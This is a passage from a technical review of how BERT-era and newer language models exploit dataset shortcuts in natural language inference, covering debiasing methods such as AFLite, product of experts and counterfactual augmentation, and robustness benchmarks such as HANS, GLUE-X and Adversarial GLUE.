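Developers can adjust a model's training examples instead of limiting the facts it receives. They can delete examples that the model could solve with a shortcut, give them less weight, or add examples that contradict the shortcut. These methods make BERT rely less on word overlap, but they often lower its MNLI score by up to three points, and none of them removes every shortcut.

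### Deleting the easy examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples whose labels are too easy to predict. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on inference data. On SNLI, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training examples, discard that tenth, and use the model to turn every other example into a vector.
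2. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, on 50,000 of these vectors and let it predict the labels of the rest. Do this for 64 random splits.
3. Give each example a score, the share of right predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

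This kind of filtering doesn't require anyone to identify a shortcut beforehand. It deleted an example that pairs "The dog is catching a treat" with "The cat is not catching a treat", a contradiction that a model can recognize from the word "not". It kept an example that pairs a sentence about people throwing tomatoes at each other with one about people having a food fight.

AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the test items in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

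| Data | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| SNLI with a random 92,000 training examples | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| SNLI after AFLite | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

On two of GLUE's own tasks, RoBERTa fell from 90.3 to 66.2 percent on MNLI and from 93.7 to 77.7 on QNLI.

A filter that keeps the hardest items will lower any model's score, though Le Bras and colleagues take these falls as a sign that the original scores were inflated. AFLite kept about a sixth of SNLI, and RoBERTa had got 7.4 percent of the original items wrong. If AFLite kept all of those, they would make up 7.4/16.7 = 44 percent of the remainder, and RoBERTa would score 56 percent without changing a single answer. We therefore can't tell from the fall to 62.6 how many of the original points came from shortcuts. People also did ten points worse on the filtered items,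 and Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may delete examples that are easy for good reasons. It deleted one in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles."

The AFLite experiment with artificial data is more informative because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves. The task was to tell apart points in two concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't do. The researchers then added features that gave away the answer for 75 percent of the points. In the version with the widest gap between the rings, AFLite cut the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5 to 50.7 percent, which is about chance. A classifier able to learn the rings fell only from 97.0 to 90.7 percent. So AFLite removed the planted shortcut and left most of the real task.

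Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 SNLI examples and tested it on other data to see whether filtering also makes better models. The HANS columns cover only pairs whose premise does not imply the hypothesis. The last column covers the items in GLUE's diagnostic set that need world knowledge or common sense.

| Training examples | HANS, same words | HANS, unbroken stretch | HANS, complete clause | Diagnostic set, knowledge |
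|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 56.4 |
| 182,000 chosen by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 | 53.9 |

Training on the filtered data clearly improved results on HANS, but the random sample did best on the knowledge items. The HANS results cover only the half of the pairs where "entailment" is the wrong answer, so a model that had merely become reluctant to give that answer would also do better. Adversarial NLI provides some evidence against that explanation. After further training on each of its three rounds, the model that started from filtered data was ahead by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points.

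Filtering has remained in use. *FinNLI* (2025), an inference dataset about finance, applies a statistical filter to examples that language models wrote.

### Letting a second model take the credit

Two groups proposed a gentler method in 2019, called product of experts: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They first train a small model that knows only the shortcut, for example by showing it only how many of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

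*p̂*(label) ∝ *p*(label) × *b*(label)

where *p* is the main model's probability and *b* is the shortcut model's. Training adjusts only the main model. At test time, the main model answers alone.

The MNLI pair "I don't care" and "I care", a contradiction, shows the effect. Suppose the shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 90 percent and the other two labels 5 percent each whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, while the main model still gives each label one third. Then *p̂* equals *b*. The push towards the right label is proportional to 1 – *p* in ordinary training and to 1 – *p̂* with the product.

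| Pair | Right label | Ordinary push | Push with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog barked all night" / "The dog barked" | Entailment | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| "I don't care" / "I care" | Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The shortcut model has already solved the first pair, so the main model learns little from it. The second pair, where the shortcut fails, now counts more than nine times as much as the first.

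A simpler alternative is to train the main model alone and weight each example by 1 – *b*(right label). In this case the weights are also 0.10 and 0.95. The two methods differ later in training, because the product depends on what the main model has learned, while the weights stay fixed.

Both methods need some training examples on which the shortcut fails. He et al. added a word to SNLI's hypotheses that indicated the label in training but not in testing. When the word was right for 90 percent of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained with a product of experts lost at most about 5. If the word were right every time, the shortcut model would predict every training label correctly and the main model would learn nothing.

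### The gain on HANS and the cost on MNLI

Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a shortcut model that measured word overlap. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing on HANS would score 50.

| Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighted examples | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Product, with adjustable trust in the shortcut model | 64.0 | 84.3 |

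Simple weighting improved HANS scores the most and lowered MNLI scores less than the plain product did. In the last version, the main model learns how much to rely on the shortcut model for each example. It can then ignore the shortcut model and go back to using the shortcut itself, which may be why this version improved so little.

Clark and colleagues warn that the HANS results varied a good deal between runs. McCoy and colleagues' ordinary BERT averaged about 55 percent on HANS, about seven points below Clark and colleagues', a gap as large as the gain from reweighting.

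The lower MNLI score is expected, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses the points it gained from that shortcut on the development set. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) points out that changing how a model trains does not repair the test set. Ranking models by GLUE score will therefore tend to favor those that still use the shortcut.

He et al. tried several shortcut models and compared the product with deleting every example the shortcut model got right. They report F1 on HANS separately for pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis and pairs where it doesn't. The table averages these scores over the three types of pair. A model that always gave one answer would score 67 for that answer and 0 for the other.

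| How BERT was trained | MNLI accuracy | HANS, implied | HANS, not implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 67 | 7 |
| Product, hypothesis-only shortcut model | 84.3 | 75 | 48 |
| Product, overlap and negation features | 81.7 | 75 | 58 |
| Deletion, hypothesis-only shortcut model | 65.5 | 69 | 52 |
| Deletion, overlap and negation features | 51.7 | 8 | 67 |

The last row shows how removing one cue can create another. Deletion left mostly examples in which word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, so BERT learned the opposite rule and almost always answered that the premise did not imply the hypothesis. AFLite probably avoids some of this because it trains new classifiers after each round of deletions, and those classifiers could learn the reversed rule too.

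The second row is odd because a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, yet discounting its predictions greatly improved BERT's results on a test of word overlap. One possible reason is that He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with the product and four without it. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), cites evidence that longer fine-tuning can greatly improve results on out-of-distribution tests. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to shortcuts.

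The improvement did not carry over well to other cues. Another test that He and colleagues used appends irrelevant phrases such as "false is not true" to the sentences. On its entailment items, BERT's F1 was 2.4 with ordinary training and 4.3 with the product, even though the shortcut model in the product had information about negation.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), a more recent test, adds little. Mathew trained a small model on SNLI with this method. Accuracy fell from 89.3 to 89.1 percent, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent. But that hypothesis-only model scored only 45.8 percent in the main results, far below the 67 percent that Gururangan and colleagues got from single words and word pairs, so it had missed most of the cues. Product-of-experts training is also a form of reweighting,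 and it is flawed because it gives less weight to every example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, including those it gets wrong. Those confident errors are the examples that best teach a model to abandon the shortcut.

### Changing an example so that its label changes

Another approach is to add examples in which the cue stays the same and the answer changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI items just enough to change the label. One premise describes a woman cutting something with scissors, which implies the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed the premise so that she was reading something about scissors, which changed the label to contradiction. The hypothesis now appears under both labels, so it no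 longer predicts the answer by itself.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after training on different mixtures.

| Training examples | Original SNLI | Revised hypotheses | Revised premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 66.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,700 original, 6,600 revised | 73.5 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 74.3 | 54.3 |

For the same amount of training data, the revised examples lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by 4.3 points and raised it on revised premises by 20. They also reduced the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier from 60.2 to 44.0 percent. However, the revised test items came from the same editing process as the revised training items, so they are not an out-of-distribution test for a model trained on such edits.

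Results on data from other sources are mixed. In sentiment analysis, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews, half of them revised, and separately on the same number of original reviews. Training with the revised reviews gave higher accuracy on Amazon reviews (85.1 percent, up from 80.0), Twitter (82.9, up from 79.3) and Yelp (89.4, up from 85.3).

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that inference models trained on the revised SNLI data did no better on other datasets than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples.

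Minimal edits may be too alike to teach a model much. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more varied changes to reviews, and in some settings these helped more than human-written edits. The evidence comes from sentiment analysis, so the result may not hold for natural language inference.

Language models can also edit inference items. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a validation set in which word pairs such as "nobody is" occur equally often with entailment and contradiction, whereas in the original training data they almost always occurred with contradiction. The researchers built this balance into the set, so it is not a finding about any model. As a side effect, only a sixth of the combined original and edited items are neutral, so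 a program that always answers "entailment" would score 41.7 percent instead of about 33.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Clark et al. and He et al. had to decide in advance what information to give their shortcut models. They knew about word overlap because McCoy et al. had already built HANS. Du et al. raise a similar problem with cleaned-up datasets, which may still contain patterns that people find hard to notice.

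*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-designed shortcut model with a weak general one. The weak model trains on the full task, and the main model then learns from the weak model's mistakes through a product of experts. The weak model is meant to find the shortcuts by itself, but it will also learn easy rules that are valid, such as that a dog is an animal, and the product of experts discounts those too.

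*UNMASK* searches for shortcuts explicitly. A language model reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, they have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, then check whether the trained model's prediction shifts. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six.

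They then balanced the training examples with respect to these patterns and used them to correct the models, which raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points in the best case. On sentiment analysis, they found no pattern that the models relied on, and balancing the data anyway did not help. Checking whether models rely on a pattern makes the method more trustworthy than one that treats every correlation in the data as a fault. However, researchers already knew about the main patterns it found on MNLI, word overlap and negation, and it will miss any pattern that doesn't fit in a line of code.

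### Can a dataset be too balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing can solve the problem of shortcuts. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

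Adding each phrase again with the opposite label would balance the pairs too, but it would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, in longer texts, if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, appears equally often with every label, the data contain no information about the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the spurious patterns and keeps the useful ones.

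Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that we should want such a dataset. People rely on default assumptions that are sometimes wrong, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and balancing would remove these assumptions from the training data. They point out that other researchers are trying to add world knowledge to models, citing the papers that introduced ERNIE and KnowBert. Balancing the training data may therefore remove knowledge that a developer is trying to add by injecting facts.

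The argument is sound against balancing every combination of words, but nobody proposes that. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, as it did for Le Bras and colleagues. Pretraining also exposes a model to most default assumptions, so removing them from one task's fine-tuning examples won't necessarily erase them from the model.

Their alternatives include training on more examples of negation and sarcasm, using few or no task examples, and letting models decline to answer, which GLUE's fixed labels don't allow. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence.

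### Applying these methods to injected knowledge

Le Bras, Clark, He, Kaushik and their colleagues all worked with models that receive only text or images, as did Mathew and the *UNMASK* researchers. We can't tell from their results whether the same methods would stop a model from exploiting extra facts it is given.

The methods would need some changes to handle retrieved facts. AFLite, as Le Bras and colleagues used it, computes its vectors from the text alone, so it could miss a pattern in the number of retrieved triples. A developer could compute the vectors from the text and the facts together. For a product of experts, the shortcut model could take only the number of links as input. In the earlier link-counting example, 20 links imply entailment with a probability of 88 percent, so an entailment item with 20 links would give an undecided main model a push of 0.12 instead of 0.50.

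Reweighting may work poorly when a cue usually rules out a wrong label but doesn't reveal the right one, much as ConceptNet may rule out the handwritten option in CommonsenseQA. When Clark and colleagues planted a cue of this kind, accuracy rose only from 68.1 percent with ordinary training to 70.4 percent with reweighting, even though reweighting was the best method on HANS. The product method reached 77.3 percent.

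In the other, a second feature of the text indicated when the cue was reliable. This breaks the product's assumption that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. When the cue was unreliable, the main model overcorrected, assigning a probability of 22.5 percent instead of a third to the label that the cue suggested. Link counts could cause the same problem, because they depend partly on which words the two sentences share.

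## Which tests reveal a score inflated by shortcuts?

To expose a score inflated by a shortcut, researchers need test items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models of BERT's generation typically lose 15 to 50 points on several such tests, though part of that loss has other causes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run the main tests on a model given facts from a knowledge graph.

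### Two metrics for injected knowledge

Roy and colleagues warned that GLUE scores alone can't show whether added knowledge improves understanding, and proposed two further metrics. The first combines a model's accuracy on GLUE with its accuracy at predicting links in the knowledge graph. To predict a link, the system adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector and checks whether the sum points in roughly the same direction as the object's vector (a cosine similarity above 0.5). If a model does well on GLUE but has a low combined score, they suspect it has learned misleading patterns. The second metric, data efficiency at *k*, is accuracy on GLUE after training on only *k* percent of the examples. They reason that good knowledge should make up for missing examples.

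The experiments covered five models at different depths of injection. Shallow injection changes only the word vectors in the first layer, and deep injection changes the vectors and the attention scores in every layer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Combined score: shallow | Combined score: deep | Half the data: shallow | Half the data: deep | All the data: shallow | All the data: deep |
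|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67 | 80 | 70 | 81 | 73 | 82 |
| RoBERTa | 65 | 79 | 71 | 81 | 73 | 82 |
| ELECTRA | 60 | 80 | 72 | 75 | 71 | 81 |
| XLNet | 65 | 81 | 69 | 80 | 73 | 83 |
| Longformer | 61 | 78 | 73 | 79 | 74 | 78 |

Deep injection beat shallow injection throughout. BERT with deep injection lost only one point when trained on half the examples, but plain BERT might lose just as little. Roy and colleagues don't report these metrics for models without added knowledge, so the results can't show that knowledge reduces the need for data.

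The combined score has a deeper problem, because a graph's vectors can predict links well even when the classifier doesn't use them. Suppose two models each have a link accuracy of 80 percent and a GLUE accuracy of 84 percent, but one reasons from the facts and the other only counts them. If the combined score is a plain average, both get 82. The metric can flag only a system whose graph vectors are poor. The GLUE score of such a system can hardly come from the facts, but reporting the two accuracies separately would show the poor vectors more clearly.

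The reported numbers are also hard to explain. The graph vectors came ready-made, so link accuracy should be the same at every depth. XLNet's GLUE accuracy rose by 10 points from shallow to deep injection, but its combined score rose by 16. A weighted average of that accuracy and a constant could have risen by at most 10. Training may have altered the vectors, but the paper doesn't describe this.

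Data efficiency can't separate knowledge from shortcuts either, because a model can also learn an easy shortcut from little data. In the earlier invented dataset of 3,000 hypotheses, half of the examples would still include about 200 with "not", about 150 of them contradictions, and a program could learn the same one-word rule from these. If injection gave a model an easy new pattern, such as the number of links, data efficiency would probably rise. Measuring it is more informative when researchers also train the model on the same share of the data with no knowledge and with random knowledge.

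The baseline also matters. The table compares Roy and colleagues' accuracies with those that *XLNet* (2019), which introduced the model, reports for the large version on GLUE's development sets. Semi-deep injection changes the vectors and the attention scores in the first layer only.

| Task | XLNet without knowledge | Shallow | Semi-deep | Deep | XLNet-large without knowledge, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
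| QQP | 74.8 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 92.3 |
| QNLI | 84.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| WNLI | 79.9 | 80.5 | 90.5 | 90.9 | not given |
| MNLI | 72.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 85.9 |

On MNLI, Roy and colleagues' baseline is 18.5 points below the published score, and even deep injection doesn't reach that score. They write that they used large models but mention 12 layers, the number in the base version. *XLNet* reports about 85.7 on MNLI for a base model with less pretraining data, 13 points above their baseline. Deep injection beat the published large model only on RTE, by about 12 items out of 277.

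### The same tasks with other data

A more direct check is to train on GLUE and test on other datasets for the same tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assembled 15 such datasets for eight of the nine tasks, all except WNLI. For example, a model trained on SST-2's film reviews is tested on reviews of restaurants and products. The fine-tuned models' average score fell by about 20 percent on these datasets.

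The table shows the results for ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, and for GPT-3.5, which received one example per label in its prompt and no training on GLUE. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 items per task.

| Task | New test data | ELECTRA: GLUE | ELECTRA: new data | GPT-3.5: GLUE | GPT-3.5: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart | 97.3 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
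| MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| QNLI | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 75.8 |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 66.2 |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 58.4 |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| STS-B | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 89.6 | 74.0 |
| CoLA | School English exams | 74.3 | 37.9 | 55.0 | 30.8 |
| Average | | 89.2 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 66.9 |

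ELECTRA lost 14.6 points on average, and GPT-3.5 lost 11.5. GPT-3.5 can't have learned much about the habits of GLUE's crowdworkers from a few examples, although Yang and colleagues warn that it may have seen some of the data in pretraining. Even so, the similar losses suggest that much of the drop comes from harder items or different labelling conventions rather than from shortcuts.

CoLA, the clearest case, accounts for almost a third of ELECTRA's total loss. Its replacement comes from multiple-choice exams in which every wrong answer counts as unacceptable. One item, "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't," is wrong because the reply contradicts itself, unlike most of the faults in CoLA. People scored only 59 on these exam items.

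People also did worse on the new data overall. They averaged 80.1, or 81.3 in a revised version from Yang and colleagues, compared with Nangia and Bowman's 87.1 on GLUE. This drop of six or seven points is only a rough guide to how much harder the new data are, because the GLUE figure comes from different workers and slightly different tasks. If that estimate is about right, shortcuts and other weaknesses peculiar to models would explain about half of ELECTRA's loss.

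On most tasks, models with higher GLUE scores also did better on the new data, but on MRPC they tended to do worse. So GLUE usually ranked these models sensibly even where it overstated their ability. If a model given extra knowledge beat its own baseline on GLUE but not on the new data, it would break this pattern, which would be a reason to suspect a shortcut.

### Small changes to the wording

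*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses 14 methods to change the wording of original items from five tasks. Some insert typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", some substitute similar words, and some rephrase the sentence. Others add a distraction such as a random web address or the phrase "and false is not true". The automatic methods search for a change that makes BERT or RoBERTa give a wrong answer.

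The researchers then filtered the results of most of these methods, keeping a changed item only if all three target models got it wrong and at least four of five crowdworkers still agreed on the original label. They also added items that people had written for other tests. The table gives average scores on the whole collection and on four parts of it.

| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | Typos | Distractions | CheckList | Adversarial NLI |
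|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 24.2 | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 22.8 |

These drops of 32 to 52 points are much larger than those on GLUE-X, mainly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the items. They also report how often the automatic attacks turned an item that a model had answered correctly into one that passed every filter. The average ranged from 2 percent on QQP to 7 percent on RTE. These rates understate each model's weakness, since the filters discarded changes that caused only one model to err. But they show that ELECTRA's score of 42 on adversarial GLUE doesn't mean that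 small edits make it answer wrongly more than half the time.

A typo also tests something other than a shortcut, because a model could understand a sentence and still fail when someone misspells its most important word. The distractions are more relevant, because "and false is not true" adds negation words, which are associated with contradiction in MNLI, without changing what follows from the premise.

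CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is more systematic. Its users list the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, then write templates for each ability and fill them with different words to produce many test items. One QNLI item from adversarial GLUE pairs a question about Tony's profession with a sentence stating that Tony and Marilyn were both executives, but that Marilyn is now an assistant. The sentence answers the question, but all three target models classified it as not answering it.

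The result of such a test is easier to interpret than an average because it points to a particular weakness. But the number of failed items can mislead, since a model that mishandles one template may fail a thousand items for a single reason. HANS is also built from templates and has the same limitation.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts make small changes by hand to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. A shortcut that worked on the original item will often fail on the changed versions. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25 percent worse on the changed items. None of the ten is a GLUE task, but one, BoolQ, is part of SuperGLUE.

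Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. This is a strict standard. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all of a set of four right only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

of the time. Consistency is therefore best for comparing models with each other, not with their ordinary accuracy. For inference, the closest equivalent is the revised SNLI data of Kaushik and colleagues, on which BERT also did much worse.

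### Items that people write to fool a model

Adversarial NLI gave people a premise and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a current model would misjudge. It then trained a stronger model on the items that fooled the model, and people tried to fool the new one. There were three rounds, with BERT as the target in the first and versions of RoBERTa in the other two.

Large models struggled with these items for years. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports second-round scores of 39.6 percent for a model with 530 billion parameters and 34.0 percent for GPT-3, both with examples in their prompts. Guessing would give about 33 percent. By late 2024 the best open models did far better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. On the third and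 hardest round, the larger ones far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70 percent.

A test built against one model is unfair to that model. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent errors. If researchers keep only the items that the first gets wrong, the first scores 0 and the second 90 percent, even though they are equally good. Wang and colleagues' results show some sign of this. On their Adversarial NLI items, BERT and RoBERTa scored 13.5 and 16.6 percent, the lowest of the six models. ELECTRA and ALBERT, which nobody had targeted, scored 26.9 percent. All six did worse than guessing, so similar models share many weaknesses.

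One remedy is to label test items by the kinds of inference they require, instead of reporting a single score. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) did this by hand for all three development sets. Researchers can then check whether a model fails on numbers or names, for example, and whether a new method improves the kind of inference it was meant to improve.

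### What else can cause a drop

Some edited items have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues write that about 90 percent of the automatic changes were invalid or ambiguous, but their own breakdown gives a lower figure, 50 to 70 percent of the changes that people checked. Automatic filters had already removed 60 to 80 percent of all changes, which either failed to fool the other models or altered too many words. Of the rest, 30 to 40 percent were rejected because the crowdworkers disagreed and another 20 to 30 percent because the label had changed. A test that skips human checking will make models look worse than they are.

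Some published tests contain items of this kind. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of SST-2 sentences that a program has rewritten in other styles. One original sentence praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". A Shakespearean version changes this to "a soberly sad look on young women", which a reader could reasonably take as criticism, but the label is still positive.

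Part of the drop on HANS may also come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap, according to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). The paper compares two sets of pairs in which the hypothesis mostly reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. Models trained on MNLI got 93.6 percent of such pairs right in MNLI's own development set but 56.2 percent in HANS. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or sentences that begin with "Probably".

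This warning is fair, but the 93.6 percent may be too high, because a model may get many of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule right by using the separate shortcut about negation. BERT also failed on HANS examples that swap subject and object, which use no unusual grammar.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial tests more generally in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Bowman helped create GLUE. They agree that ordinary benchmarks are broken, because unreliable models score so highly that better ones can't stand out. But they argue that building a test from items current models get wrong guarantees low scores while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure. Such a test can omit whatever the target model already handles, even if it is central to the task. They want benchmarks that cover the task well, have correct and unambiguous labels,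 include enough items to separate good models, and don't reward social bias.

Their case is strong when the aim is to rank models or to estimate how well a model will do in ordinary use. It is weaker when the aim is diagnosis, because HANS can show that BERT ignored who did what to whom without resembling everyday English. Better labels and more items also won't remove a shortcut if the training and test data both reflect the same writers' habits, so removing it would depend mostly on their first requirement, that a test cover the task well.

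Public tests also lose their value as developers learn from them. Dehghani and colleagues describe a life cycle in which a benchmark gains followers, matures and gives way to a harder version, as SNLI did to MNLI. Diagnostic tests can lose their value too. BERT learned to pass HANS when McCoy and colleagues trained it on similar examples, and a few examples in a prompt can have some of the same effect. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that the 530-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on HANS without examples, but improved greatly when the prompt included some. A high score may then show only that the model has picked up the test's pattern.

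Wang and colleagues try to stop models from seeing the test items in advance by keeping them secret, so developers have to upload their models to get a score. But the automatically generated items are edits of GLUE's public development sets, and a model that has memorised the originals could have an advantage. Writing new items after a model's training ends, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did in 2026, is safer, but each generation of models needs a new set.

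### Where newer models stand

Large language models are close to the ceiling on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 items on which Llama 3.1 405B was marked wrong and found room for disagreement in every one. On one of them, 31 of 100 people had given the model's answer. Further gains may mostly reflect better guesses at which answer the original crowdworkers preferred. Contamination doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When the researchers trained two models from scratch and set aside the test items whose text also appeared in the training data, the scores hardly changed.

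Results on reworded items are less reassuring. Deniz and colleagues ran adversarial GLUE and a larger successor on more than 50 models in 2025, and single out GPT-4o as vulnerable, especially on items based on MNLI. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, rewrote items from MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2 in three ways: as paraphrases, with small changes of wording or grammar, and with changes that a language model had designed to confuse. For 17 models they then calculated

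*R* = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃) / 3*A*₀

where *A*₀ is the accuracy on the original items and the other three are the accuracies on the rewritten ones. When Claude gave its single most likely answer, *R* was between 0.79 and 0.82 on the four tasks. The paper doesn't specify which version of Claude this was, and the other models are mostly from GPT-4o's generation or earlier.

The ratio *R* makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing also earns points. If a model scores 95 percent on SST-2 and *R* is 0.80, it scores 76 percent on the rewritten items. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the model has kept only 26 of its 45 points above chance, or 58 percent.

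Joshi and colleagues report that Claude's ratio rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 when they sampled ten answers and took the most common one. They conclude that testing with only one answer per question understates a model's ability. A gain this large is surprising for a choice between two or three labels, since the most common answer in a sample should usually be the model's most likely answer anyway. It would make more sense if the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

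*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that models become robust to rewording as they get better at a task, and that different kinds of change act much like random noise. It also finds few cases in which a model does well on the original wording but badly on paraphrases, the pattern expected from memorising the test. The two papers may disagree partly because they test different changes, and replacing spaces in a prompt with tabs is much milder than asking a language model to confuse the reader.

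Neither kind of rewording is a good test for shortcuts, because many cues survive it. For example, a paraphrase of a sentence with "not" will usually still contain a negation. The cue-free items of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis test for shortcuts more directly, and recent models got nearly all of them right. On present evidence, deliberately confusing wording causes large models more trouble than the old cues in MNLI do.

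### Testing models with injected knowledge

The studies that come closest to testing a model with injected knowledge on these benchmarks have mixed results. *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer across NLP Tasks* (2019) describes a version of BERT with extra layers for representing the structure of language, but no outside facts. After training on MNLI, it did better than BERT on some of the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and worse on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong one. The researchers suspect that it relied more on MNLI's shortcuts than BERT did. If so, an added module can make a model rely more on shortcuts in the text even when the module adds no facts.

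By contrast, KIM, the model with WordNet, had a far larger lead over the same model without WordNet on Breaking NLI than on MNLI. If WordNet had only given KIM new patterns to exploit in its training data, KIM's lead should have shrunk on the unfamiliar items. But KIM predates BERT, and Breaking NLI tests the kind of fact that WordNet contains, so the result may not carry over to other models or tasks. KI-BERT also did well on SciTail, one of the datasets in GLUE-X, but its developers trained it on SciTail first, so that was not an out-of-distribution test.

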